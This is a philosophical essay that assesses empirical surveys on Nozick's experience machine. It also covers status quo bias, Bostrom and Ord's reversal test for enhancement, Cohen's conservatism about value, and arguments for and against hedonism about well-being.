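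Buscicchi thinks the complaint about students is misplaced, because the experimenters wanted to challenge philosophers' use of an intuition and didn't need to find out what people in general think. This seems to dismiss the complaint too quickly, because the argument against hedonism starts from what the great majority of reasonable people value. A survey of first-year students can undermine that argument only if other people would answer similarly.

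Smith also doubted that people filling in a questionnaire can share the state of mind of someone who really faces such a decision. Buscicchi replies that their detachment is an advantage, since people feeling strong emotion are likely to judge less rationally. That is a good reply if the questionnaire leaves out only emotion, but it may also leave out careful thought. Someone with a real offer would think hard about what each life would contain, while a student with a few minutes before a lecture may not.

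Smith's most important objection concerns friends and family. People who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they have ever known, at least as far as they can tell. Weijers used the same feature in a reversed story, in which a philosopher visits reality and finds it similar to the world he knows but a little more mundane. Most of his friends and family turn out to be in machines or not to exist, and his real father is not the person he knows as "Dad". Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine when he presents this story than when he presents Nozick's, though he gives no figures. The reluctance to leave could come from attachment to the status quo in general or to particular people.

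If people stay in the machine to keep their friends, "bias" may be the wrong word. Losing one's friends seems a good reason not to move to Monaco. In his later paper, Weijers accepts that this difference between the cases may have made De Brigard's subjects look considerably more biased than they were, though he thinks a non-negligible bias would remain. Earlier he had argued that hedonists should welcome the alternative explanation, because if it is rational to stay in a machine for the sake of relationships there, a life does not have to be real to be worth preferring. But a person who gives up a more enjoyable life to keep her friends is not following hedonism either. She may think her friendships are good for her apart from the pleasure they bring, even though she has just learned that the friends were simulated.

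Weijers tested the importance of relationships in a survey of American adult workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined that it was 2062 and they were deciding whether to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. They had tried one before and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Each machine served one person, so everyone they met inside would be simulated, including enhanced versions of their favourite people. Participants were asked to ignore the effects on others, assume that the machine always worked, and say what would be best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept.

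A second group of 101 read the same story with one addition. All their family and friends had already accepted places in machines, so there would be no further contact with them in reality or in a machine. Acceptance rose by 26 points to 68 per cent. Since the machine on offer was the same in both versions, the increase must come from what people expected to find if they stayed outside. Much of the apparent loyalty to reality may therefore be attachment to family and friends.

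In the talk, Weijers sums up the result by saying that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The share of people who stayed outside did fall by almost half, from 58 to 32 per cent, but this counts how many people changed sides and does not measure how much any of them valued reality. Reality without friends is also lonelier and presumably less pleasant, so the addition changed the amount of pleasure outside as well as the relationships. Someone already weighing pleasure against reality might have switched for that reason alone.

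In the first version, people were less likely to stay outside the machine if they were more interested in virtual reality, more often depressed during the past week, or more "close-minded", which here meant disliking disagreement and questions with several answers. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for interest in virtual reality cut the odds of staying outside by more than a third. These results are provisional, since Weijers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and interest in virtual reality and depression no longer predicted the answer in the version where everyone's friends had plugged in. The result for depression at least makes sense, because the offer is worth more to someone whose ordinary life contains little pleasure.

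### A pill in place of the machine

In *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) changed the device from a machine to a pill. When offered a short version of the experience machine, 29 per cent of people accepted, compared with 53 per cent for a pill that would produce pleasurable experiences. The pill removes much of the strangeness from the case, since it involves no tank or electrodes and most people have taken a pill to feel better.

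The pill also doesn't cut a person off from reality. As Buscicchi points out, it changes how she feels but not how she perceives the world, perhaps somewhat like cocaine or amphetamines. She goes on living among real people and doing real things, but she risks having feelings that don't suit her situation, such as cheerfulness at a funeral. The choice is therefore between pleasure and appropriate feelings, rather than between pleasure and reality as in Nozick's case.

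A *framing effect* is a change of verdict caused by wording or presentation when the relevant facts stay the same. Replacing the machine with the pill changes a fact that matters to Nozick, whether the user stays in contact with reality, so the different response is not clearly a framing effect. Nozick could accept the pill without giving up anything he said about contact with reality. To show a framing effect, Hindriks and Douven would also have had to offer a pill that put its user into a complete simulation. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 24-point rise is due to the less off-putting device and how much to keeping the real world. The result does suggest that many people do not object to artificially produced pleasure as such, which is consistent with a theory that values reality.

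### Imaginative resistance among students and philosophers

Survey participants were also asked to explain their choices, and many of their explanations conflicted with the story. *Imaginative resistance* is a failure to accept the stipulations of a thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine will break down when the author has said that it works. Buscicchi reports that 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey showed signs of it. Another 10 per cent showed what Weijers calls overactive imagination, which means exaggerating features of the story or reacting to ones it doesn't contain. Nine per cent of those who refused said roughly that coming out every two years would be depressing. That is a fair reading of the 1974 text, but a hedonist could give the same reason.

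The number of answers that count as failures depends on who sorts them. Weijers classified the complaint that the machine is "scary or unnatural" as overactive imagination, but Buscicchi objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Students also wrote that they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others. Nozick ruled that reason out on the ground that the others could plug in too, which makes the answer look like resistance. But as Weijers notes, this ground brings the reader's family back into the decision. A reader might reasonably hesitate to make such a choice for her children.

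Most of the refusals remain even if we discard every one that Weijers assigned to either kind of failure. If we keep every acceptance, that leaves about 37 refusals against 13 acceptances, so nearly three-quarters of the remaining students still prefer reality. This calculation takes people's explanations at face value, which Weijers warns may be a mistake, because a person can give a respectable reason for a choice that had an unconscious cause. Some who wrote that they valued reality may have been picturing a power cut. The surveys don't show how many, and the same doubt applies to the reasons of those who accepted.

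In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Guido Löhr reported evidence against the expertise defence, the view that philosophers' training protects them from such mistakes. Philosophers gave inconsistent answers across several versions of the case, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople showed failures of imagination. One philosopher said they could not ignore "my husband and son". Buscicchi adds that philosophers may have a bias of their own, since their textbooks have long taught that one should refuse the machine.

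Weijers gave each student only one scenario, so his results show that groups answered differently but not whether any one person would have answered another version differently. Löhr's comparisons show that individuals do give different answers to different versions. He also describes an earlier finding that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

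Published arguments can also show imaginative resistance. Ben Bramble claims that the machine could not provide the full pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence is too primitive to imitate another person's expressions and gestures. But Nozick stipulated that the machine can do this. Buscicchi treats a worry of Christopher Belshaw's in the same way. Belshaw argues that an ordinary person who suddenly wrote as well as Proust would notice something odd, so the machine would have to change his memory and character so much that he might no longer be the same person. Buscicchi answers that Nozick's story implies that the user survives. The charge of resistance is less convincing here, because Nozick never says how the machine preserves the user's identity, and asking whether two features of a story are compatible is different from refusing to accept either of them.

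### What unstable verdicts establish

Across these experiments, the share of people who choose the machine runs from about 10 per cent in Rowland's survey to 87 per cent when the alternative is prison. Some of this variation is reasonable, since people who prefer a simulation to a prison cell, or who plug in once their friends have gone, may have stable values and be responding to different facts. Nozick's argument is in trouble because choices also change with details that should not matter if people are simply weighing pleasure against reality, such as which life they are already in. These effects seem to be real, though the evidence for their size is weak.

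Weijers and Nicholls use the experiments to challenge two steps of the inference to the best explanation. The first is the empirical claim that the vast majority of people prefer reality, which they say is false when the scenario is free of distorting features. The second is the claim that valuing reality best explains the preference. They reject it because people's judgements shift so much with changes to the status quo that philosophers had thought irrelevant. The 42 per cent who accepted in 2018 and the roughly even split over Boris support the first criticism well. The data do not establish the second, because a person who dislikes change can also care about what is real.

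De Brigard (2025) goes further in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, arguing that status quo bias and risk aversion may account for people's reluctance to plug in. He points to virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. This is useful evidence that people can enjoy simulated surroundings and care about what happens there. But Second Life's users know they are in a simulation, can log out, and spend their time with other real people, so they give up far less contact with reality than the person in Nozick's tank.

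Hedonism also has difficulty with the results. The machine in Weijers's scenarios is vastly more enjoyable than real life, so a hedonist should expect people who judge well-being correctly to choose it. Yet about 45 per cent chose reality for Boris. In 2018, 58 per cent chose reality for themselves, and 32 per cent did so even when their friends and family were out of reach. Further biases may explain these answers, but a hedonist who says so needs evidence of those biases too. Weijers concludes that responses to his least biased scenario give no strong evidence for or against mental state theories. He had earlier warned that hedonism still faces other objections, such as the case of a businessman whose family and colleagues deceive him.

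The experiments show that people may refuse the machine for reasons unconnected with the value of reality. This brings the likelihood ratio for a refusal closer to 1, which removes much of the support that Nozick's case seemed to give his conclusion. It does not bring the ratio below 1, so people's refusals do not count in favour of hedonism.

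## Enhanced lives and whether preferring the present state is an error

Someone with an enhanced life stays in the real world, so nobody can object that she has lost contact with reality. People still object that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons, or that a much longer life would be worth less to the person living it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that status quo bias produces many of these judgements. To check, they ask people to consider a change in the opposite direction from their present state, whereas the reversed experience machine asks people to imagine a different starting point.

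### The reversal test

The test has four steps:

1. Someone judges that raising a trait, such as intelligence, would make things worse overall.
2. We ask her whether lowering it would also make things worse.
3. If she says yes, she is committed to thinking that the present level is a *local optimum*, meaning that it is better than the levels a little above and a little below it.
4. We ask her why the present level should be the best one. If she has no good answer, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

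The test works because a trait like intelligence could take many values and few of them can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if human beings had one of those few. Bostrom and Ord mainly ask whether enhancement would be good for society, but they say the test also applies to a person's decisions about her own life, and to mood and lifespan as well as intelligence.

One of their examples is a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried that a much longer life might be worth less. The council noticed that this raised the question of whether lives were already too long. It said it would not want to shorten them, but didn't explain why the present length should be about right. Michael Sandel, by contrast, may pass the test. He objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what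 their children are like, so he isn't defending the present level.

People who defend the present level can give several legitimate reasons, one of which is that evolution set it. If a larger heart relative to the body had worked better, our ancestors would probably have evolved one. But Bostrom and Ord point out that large brains used to have drawbacks because food was scarce and childbirth dangerous, and that these drawbacks have mostly gone. Evolution also selects for reproduction, not well-being. This matters a great deal for mood, since anxious people may have left more descendants than contented ones without being any better off. The same reply applies to *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), an essay which suggests that status quo bias probably has some lasting adaptive value.

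Transition costs are another reason why preferring the present state may not be an error. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching could still be a mistake for the United States. Bostrom and Ord reply that people would bear the transition costs of enhancement once and enjoy the benefits permanently. This reply is plausible when the cost is rewriting school curricula, but less so when enhancement ends someone's marriage.

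People can also cite risk as a reason to prefer the present state. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty includes unexpected gains, and they imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to acquire modern intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature or jokes, so failing to imagine a benefit is weak evidence against it. However, we already believe this change turned out well, and we are the ones who acquired the intelligence, so the example doesn't show how often such changes turn out well.

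### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to account for these reasons. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Should they add more poison to the water to stop this?

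Almost everyone will say no. But leaving the water alone has the same result as if people had enhanced themselves without any accident. Bostrom and Ord argue that if this result is good in one case, there is a strong presumption that it is good in the other. The example separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of a trait and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Anyone who wanted to keep the present level because of the risks of a higher one or the burdens of moving to it should want to keep it here too.

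The poison complicates the example. People might refuse to put a toxin in the water because they object to harming anyone, even if they saw no advantage in being cleverer. It would be better to ask whether everyone should take a harmless pill that keeps intelligence at its current level. I suspect most people would still say no, but then their answer would reflect their view of intelligence.

Neither test always favours change. If everyone grew four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to make up for it. We might use growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, then stop using it once the cause of the fall had gone. The preference for the present average height survives both tests because there is a specific reason for it.

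### Raised mood and greater memory

Suppose a treatment permanently raised a person's usual mood a little, but good and bad news still affected her as much as before. One test for someone who thinks this would be worse for her is to ask whether it would be good to wake up slightly sadder every morning. If not, a second test is the double reversal. Suppose a lingering virus lowers everyone's mood, and a permanent treatment exactly offsets it. When the virus dies out, people are about to become more cheerful than they have ever been, and it is hard to see why they should take a pill to prevent this. Both tests therefore count against the verdict that slightly happier people would be worse off, unless someone can say what is special about the present average.

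A verdict against a treatment that would keep a person cheerful whatever happened is easier to defend. Such a treatment would change her sensitivity to events as well as her average mood. With too little sensitivity, she might not grieve for a friend or notice that her marriage was failing, and with too much she might be unable to get out of bed. This suggests that the best level is somewhere in the middle, but it doesn't show that people already have it.

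Hardly anyone would deliberately damage her own memory or intellect, so someone who opposes a slight improvement to either needs a reason. Some critics say that intelligence only helps people get ahead of others, so the benefit would vanish if everyone had more of it. But then it should also do no harm if everyone lost the same amount, which few people would accept. There is a better reason to oppose a memory that never loses anything, because forgetting may help people get over humiliations and forgive their friends.

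The tests are much weaker for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. Suppose that well-being is highest at some level of memory and falls off equally on either side. Raising and lowering memory by *d* will then both reduce well-being exactly when the best level is within *d*/2 of the present one. If the best level is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 points of the present level on some scale, the chance that both changes would be bad is only 2.5 per cent when *d* is 5 points, but 50 per cent when *d* is 100. A person can therefore reject both a vastly greater memory and a vastly smaller one without assuming a great coincidence.

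Bostrom and Ord could reply by dividing the large change into small steps. They imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a treatment and then a recovery, until the average person is far more intelligent than anyone expected. The challenge is to identify the point at which people should have refused the treatment or kept the poison. The series resembles Heathwood's series of longer and longer lives. Each step seems to be an improvement, but the later steps begin with minds unlike any that have existed, and our confidence about the first few steps doesn't extend to them. Clarke (2016) also argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way of meeting its burden of proof.

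### Attachment to what already exists

A deeper reply to the reversal test is that it can be rational to prefer something partly because it already exists. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen thinks that a sculptor who destroyed a statue to make a slightly better one from the same material would be treating the first as a mere container for beauty, when he ought to value that particular statue. People can also value a thing because of their own relation to it, as a woman might keep her wedding dress even if she could have a finer one.

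Cohen applied this briefly to enhancement. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, quote his remark that he would not want genetic engineering to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the package that makes us the creatures we cherish. But they find that his view supports no general objection to enhancement. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias and that justice always outweighs it. Some enhancements also preserve what people value. A drug that stopped memory from declining with age would enhance a person beyond what is normal while conserving something she already has. Danaher (2016), in *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement*, argues that Cohen's view gives strong reasons to prioritize developing enhancements.

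Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. Unlike Bostrom and Ord, he doesn't define the bias as a mistake. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones, however good the replacements are. The bare fact that something exists, though, may be no reason to keep it. If a genie could move British traffic to the right-hand side without expense or disruption, tradition alone wouldn't seem to be a reason to refuse.

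This gives opponents of enhancement an answer at step 4 of the reversal test. Either raising or lowering human intelligence could destroy valuable existing things, such as our present ways of life, so there is some reason to reject both. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh the loss.

*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen has simply turned the bias into a principle, since we already know that people irrationally favour the status quo. This worry is serious because the bias could make Cohen's principle seem plausible even if it were false. But the intuition behind the principle is more selective than a bias towards whatever exists. It applies to children and statues, but not to banknotes or the side of the road we drive on. Nebel himself warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it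 to rationalise preferences they would have anyway.

Relationships are probably the most convincing case. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that radical cognitive enhancement would undermine them. If only one partner became vastly more intelligent, the couple might end up like an adult and a child. If both did, their interests could diverge. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, thinks these predictions are too pessimistic. A music-lover who outgrew Bach would probably still love music, and could share it with an enhanced partner. Davies nonetheless accepts that some people have reason to hesitate. He compares them to a young radical who fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has reason to resist the change now, even though she would be quite satisfied afterwards.

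### Better for the person, but reasonable to decline

Cohen's principle is about what we have reason to preserve, and it explicitly allows that the replacement may be better. So it doesn't imply that an enhanced life would be worse for the person who leads it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, considers a case in which losing something you value would make way for something you would value even more, leaving you barely better off overall. He thinks that he should still prevent your loss if he easily can. Since the loss wouldn't be bad for you overall, that can't be his reason for preventing it.

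In his earlier paper, Nebel suggests that people doing what they have reason to do can itself make an outcome better. But an outcome can be better in this way without being better *for* anyone. To reach a conclusion about well-being, we would need to add that preserving what a person values is good for her.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey denies that preferences shaped by the status quo determine what is good for someone. In his example, Erin wants to be a dancer, fails, becomes a painter and trains herself to prefer painting. Dorsey thinks her new preference doesn't make the painter's life better for her, because how likely a life is to happen can't affect whether it is better than another. Nebel objects that this reasoning would rule out counting transition costs, which depend on where a person starts. Dorsey could answer that these costs are part of the life that includes the change, so we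 can count them when we compare the two whole lives.

Nebel's other objection is harder to answer. He asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. The athlete would have little of his love of philosophy, and Nebel doesn't see why his actual attitudes should be irrelevant to what is good for him. Heathwood's Brand-New Life raises the same problem. If a desire theory counts a person's present desires, her attachments can make the enhanced life worse for her. Heathwood prefers to count the desires she would have after losing those attachments, in which case they can't make it worse.

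According to hedonism, attachment matters to well-being only through how the person feels. Cohen's principle also seems wrong about pleasures themselves, as Nebel argues in the later paper, since nobody has reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it. So it would be odd to keep one's present mood out of loyalty to it. A person might still refuse a treatment that dulled her grief for a friend, but she would be doing so out of loyalty to the friend.

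A person may reasonably decline an enhanced life that would be better for her, unless her present desires determine what is good for her. This makes her refusal weaker evidence about well-being. We can partly avoid the problem by asking about a child not yet conceived, who has no marriage, projects or personality to lose. If people think that a slightly more cheerful temperament would be worse for the child, they can't appeal to the child's attachments. They would have to explain what is wrong with being more cheerful, or why the present human average happens to be best.

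## Comparing a real life with a simulated one that feels the same

When we judge enhancement by asking about a child not yet conceived, our present attachments don't influence the verdict. Some philosophers have changed the experience machine thought experiment in a similar way, comparing two whole lives, one real and one simulated, instead of asking whether we would plug in.

Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, describes P, who writes a great novel, makes significant scientific discoveries, and is brave, kind, witty and loving. She makes the major choices in her life herself and enjoys all of it. Q spends her life from birth in an experience machine that gives her copies of P's experiences. Neither woman could tell from her experiences which life was hers. Hedonism implies that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp, who is defending hedonism, expects most people to recoil from this.

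In Crisp's story, nobody enters a machine, so nobody gives up a familiar life, leaves a family behind or fears the electrodes. The comparison also avoids Belshaw's worry about whether the user would survive, because Q has no earlier life to forget.

But P and Q differ in several ways. P acts, while Q receives a recording. P's friends exist, her beliefs about her own life are true, and other people read her novel. If P is better off, then something besides how a life feels matters to well-being, so hedonism and every other mental state theory are false. That would not show which of these differences matters.

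The philosopher Shelly Kagan had already made a similar comparison without a machine. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) retell it, two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One of them was right. The other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the business, which was about to go bankrupt. The two men's lives felt the same, so hedonism implies that they were equally well off.

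Weijers and Nicholls think that Kagan's case makes the newer comparisons almost redundant, because the main difference is that the businessman is selfishly deceived rather than placed in a simulation. But that difference makes it useful to have both cases. People might rate the businessman's life lower because others wronged him, but a simulated life need not involve any betrayal. Disgust at the tank might lower their rating of the simulated life, but it wouldn't explain a low rating for the businessman, who lived in an ordinary house. If people judge both lives to be worse than their real counterparts, the reason is more likely to be something the two share, such as being wrong about nearly everything one cares about.

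Kagan also found it very plausible that anything that benefits a person must involve her intrinsic properties, meaning roughly facts about her own body and mind. A secret affair is not such a fact about the husband. If Kagan is right, the deceived businessman may have had a worse *life* than the other even though the two *men* were equally well off. So the verdict that the deceived man's life went worse counts against hedonism only if it is a judgement about how well off he was.

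### Lin's argument premise by premise

In Lin's comparison, A and B have lives that feel exactly the same, but B's takes place in an experience machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. Lin's argument needs only the premises that A is higher in welfare and that he would not be if hedonism were true. Weijers and Nicholls expand it to show what supports the claim about A:

1. If the vast majority of reasonable people have the direct intuition that A is higher in welfare than B, it is reasonable to believe that he is, unless there is good reason to think they are mistaken.
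2. The vast majority of reasonable people do have this intuition.
3. Therefore it is reasonable to believe that A is higher in welfare than B.
4. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in welfare than B.
5. Therefore it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Premise 4 seems to follow from the definition of hedonism, since the two lives contain the same pleasures and pains. The philosopher Fred Feldman has proposed theories that might be exceptions, because on them the value of a pleasure depends partly on other things, such as whether the person is pleased about something true. Lin agrees with critics who doubt that these theories are genuine forms of hedonism. Whether or not they are, they imply that two lives can feel the same but differ in well-being.

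Hedonists may complain that the argument is circular, because nobody who accepts hedonism will grant that A is better off. Lin replies that the premises of any valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is, so this can't be what makes an argument circular. On one account he discusses, an argument is circular if people's only reasons to accept its premise depend on already accepting its conclusion. This one probably isn't, since someone who has never heard of hedonism can still think that A has the better life.

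Lin claims that his argument has two advantages over Nozick's. Status quo bias can't affect the comparison, he says, because neither A nor B switches lives. The argument also doesn't depend on whether people would plug in, whether they should, or what they want, so it avoids the doubtful step from what most people value to what is good for them. Heathwood's point that someone may reasonably decline a life that would be better for her doesn't count against Lin's argument, because neither A nor B declines a life.

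The comparison may not escape status quo bias altogether. Neither A nor B moves from one kind of life to the other, but as far as the reader knows, she lives in reality, so A's life is the kind she is used to. Weijers and Nicholls suggest reducing this bias by describing two lives that both differ greatly from the reader's own. The machine itself may still put people off. These possibilities matter because premise 1 excludes intuitions that people have good reason to think mistaken.

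### Rowland's survey

Rowland asked 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to make a comparison of this kind, using a variation on Weijers's story about Boris, the stranger who has spent half his life in a machine. In Rowland's version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality. Both of the lives he can choose would be equally long and happy, and the machine is safe. Boris has to choose, because he will die if he picks neither. As in Weijers's survey, participants said what would be best for Boris himself and explained their answer.

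Seventy-three people chose the real life and eight chose the machine. Seven of the eight wrote explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. So almost nobody who accepted the terms of the story preferred the machine. But these explanations show that some participants ignored the statement that the two lives were equally happy and safe. Others may have made the opposite mistake and assumed the real life would turn out better.

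A convinced hedonist should say that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, but the survey had no box for that answer. Buscicchi thinks this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland anticipated the objection and gave three reasons to think that few participants would have ticked such a box. Only one of the 73 participants wrote that the choice made no difference. Most explained that reality matters in itself. And if many had thought the lives equally good, they should have divided about evenly between the two boxes, so many more than eight would have chosen the machine. Even if all eight who chose it were indifferent, an even split would imply only about sixteen indifferent participants, a fifth of the sample.

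The written explanations are useful evidence, but they may exaggerate how firmly people held the view. Participants had to choose a life and then justify the choice, and contact with reality was almost the only difference they could mention. Weijers and Nicholls warn that people often use deliberate reasoning to justify what they have already decided by gut feeling. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, makes the related complaint that the earlier surveys by De Brigard and Weijers gave participants no way to say that they didn't know which life to choose, that they found the choice difficult, or how sure they were.

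### When reality costs nothing

Weijers and Nicholls raise a more general difficulty, which they call the *freebie problem*. Reasonable people are not completely certain of any theory of well-being. If two lives differ only in that one includes something that might be good, and including it has no downside, they should choose that life. Their choice then shows only that they think the extra thing might be valuable.

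Suppose a hedonist is 95 per cent confident that only pleasure matters. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that contact with reality is also good, in which case it would add four points to a life on a ten-point scale. The expected gain from choosing the real life is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 points. She should therefore choose reality for Boris, even though she thinks the two lives are almost certainly equally good.

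Other theories of well-being face the same problem. Weijers and Nicholls imagine someone who believes that only the satisfaction of certain desires makes a life go well. She has to choose between two lives that satisfy those desires equally, one full of pleasant feelings and the other full of unpleasant ones. Even if she firmly supports her theory, she should choose the pleasant life in case her theory is wrong. If that choice refuted her theory, similar choices would refute every theory that leaves out any plausible good.

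The freebie problem undermines Rowland's third reason, because hedonists with any doubts would all choose reality rather than divide evenly between the boxes. So Rowland's percentages can't distinguish people who think reality matters enormously from people who think it might matter a little.

It is less damaging to Lin's argument. Weijers and Nicholls treat choosing a life, preferring it and intuiting that it is more valuable as effectively equivalent in most cases, but they differ for the hedonist just described. She would choose the real life, but if asked whether it is higher in welfare, she would answer "probably not". Heathwood's case of Giles, who dies after two days in a coma, also suggests that people can keep caution out of a judgement about welfare. On some theories health is good in itself, and a healthy kidney does Giles no harm, so caution would favour giving him one. Heathwood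 nonetheless judged that Giles was no better off with it.

That is one philosopher's judgement, and it doesn't show what survey participants do. Rowland asked what Boris should choose, and a question about choice invites a cautious answer. To support premise 2 of Lin's argument, a survey would have to ask which life is better for the person living it, and let participants answer that the two are equally good.

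### Putting a price on reality

If A is better off than B, hedonism is false, but this doesn't show how much reality matters, since B's life contains no extra pleasure to weigh against it. To find out, we have to ask how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

Let *p* be someone's confidence in hedonism and *r* the value she thinks reality would have if hedonism were false. If both theories value pleasure equally, she should prefer the machine once it offers more than (1 − *p*) × *r* in extra pleasure. If *r* is four points, this threshold is 0.2 points for the hedonist who is 95 per cent confident and four points for someone certain that hedonism is false. The amount of extra pleasure at which a person switches is therefore much more informative than her choice when the amounts are equal.

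Weijers and Nicholls propose a test in which participants rate two lives. One person has very positive experiences throughout a life in a perfectly working machine, and another has slightly positive experiences throughout a life in reality. Participants rate each life from 1 to 10 for how good it was for the person living it, so they can give both the same score. Weijers and Nicholls think it is reasonable to reject hedonism unless the vast majority of acceptable responses favour the machine life. This seems too hard on hedonism, because even if hedonism were true, dislike of the machine could stop a vast majority from favouring the machine life.

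Existing surveys roughly show how people trade pleasure against reality. About 10 per cent chose the machine for Boris when the lives were equally pleasant, compared with just over half in Weijers's survey, where the machine was vastly more enjoyable. The samples and wording differed, so the gap does not precisely measure the effect of pleasure. Still, roughly 45 per cent in Weijers's survey chose reality even though it meant giving up a great deal of pleasure on Boris's behalf.

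Rowland explains the pattern with *Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism*, the view that reality is good for people but pleasure matters more. Rowland's example is someone who is miserable, in pain, alone, and achieving nothing, and who can escape only by plugging into a machine. Plugging in would surely be better for this person, and one can say so while still thinking that reality is good.

The example shows that enough suffering can outweigh contact with reality. It doesn't show that pleasure matters more in general, because someone who thought the two equally important could give the same advice. "More important" also has no clear meaning until we specify how much pleasure we are comparing with how much contact with reality. The survey results fit a weaker view equally well, that both are good and people differ about how much of one makes up for a loss of the other.

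Stevenson argues that people who respond to the experience machine are weighing gains against losses, not reporting intuitions about which things are good for a person, and that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood this. Stevenson also divides well-being into two dimensions, how well a person is *doing* and how well her life is *going*. A theory that lists only subjective goods accounts for the first, and a strict objective-list theory accounts for the second. The machine offers a gain in one dimension and a loss in the other.

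The idea that people weigh reality against pleasure explains disagreement about the machine more easily than the assumption that some people are hedonists and others are not. Two people can agree that pleasure and reality are both good and still reach opposite conclusions about a particular offer, just as two people who value both money and free time may disagree about whether to take a job. So even if a majority chose the machine, hedonists couldn't conclude that most people accept hedonism. And if people really are weighing reality against pleasure, hedonists have to explain why people give reality any weight, since hedonists think it has none.

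### Admiration for the real life

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suggest that moral judgement affects the comparison. As Buscicchi summarises their argument, the real life is morally better because it contributes something to the world, which the simulated one does not, and people confuse being morally better with being better for the person who lives it. People could make this mistake even if hedonism were false, and Buscicchi cites evidence that ordinary people don't sharply separate the two kinds of value by default.

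Moral admiration could well explain part of the reaction to Crisp's example, since P is a model of virtue whose discoveries benefit other people. This explanation works less well for Kagan's businessmen, because the deceived man may have been just as kind and generous as the other. He may even have given more, since his family and neighbours were all taking advantage of him. If his life still seems to have gone worse for him, admiration for the other man's contribution can't be the reason. A survey could test the explanation by comparing a real hermit who climbs mountains for his own enjoyment with a simulated one, since neither contributes anything to others.

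### Wanting reality because it usually pays

Other hedonists try to explain where the desire for reality comes from. Matthew Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure determines how all our other desires form. On his account, people come to want contact with reality because those who keep track of what is really happening usually do better and enjoy themselves more. They go on wanting it even in an imaginary case where it brings no pleasure.

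Buscicchi objects that this argument depends on psychological hedonism, to which the experience machine looks like a counterexample. Most people refuse the machine even though it is the more pleasant option, so a psychological hedonist has to claim that they refuse because of an unconscious desire for pleasure. The objection is strong if Silverstein means that people who refuse are seeking pleasure at that moment, but weaker if he means only that past pleasures produced the desire behind their refusal. For example, a man who started reading history because he enjoyed it may now want to know the truth about a battle even when it depresses him.

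Rawlette (2010) argues in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?* that hedonism may even justify treating other things as good in themselves. Crisp makes a similar point using the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim directly at pleasure often get less of it. Someone who cares about her friends only for the pleasure they bring will probably enjoy them less than someone who cares about them for their own sake. If hedonism were true, people would therefore have good reason to develop attitudes that seem to conflict with it. This reasoning is not circular, because we are only working out what we should expect to observe if hedonism were true. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a preference for reality becomes more probable given hedonism, so it is weaker evidence against hedonism.

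But being a reliable source of pleasure doesn't make something seem good in itself. Health is as reliable a source as any, yet Giles's sound kidney seems to do him no good. Most people also see, on reflection, that money is useful only for what it buys. Hedonists need to explain why reality keeps its apparent value in these comparisons when health and money lose theirs.

Rawlette suspects that people are still responding to practical reasons that the case is meant to exclude. Telling people to ignore something doesn't always change their intuitions, so she thinks philosophers should give concrete details that would make those reasons irrelevant. Readers might then feel less negative about the machine. The participants who thought Boris would be happier in one life, despite being told otherwise, support her point about instructions.

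If past pleasure fully explains why people value reality, they would value it whether or not it was good for them, and the likelihood ratio of their verdict would be 1. Silverstein concludes that such intuitions are not evidence against hedonism. Lin replies that this explanation still wouldn't support hedonism, because pleasure's role in forming our desires is not a reason to think that only pleasure is good for us. Lin compares this with evolution. Even if we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it doesn't follow that our judgement that reproduction is good is more reliable than our other judgements.

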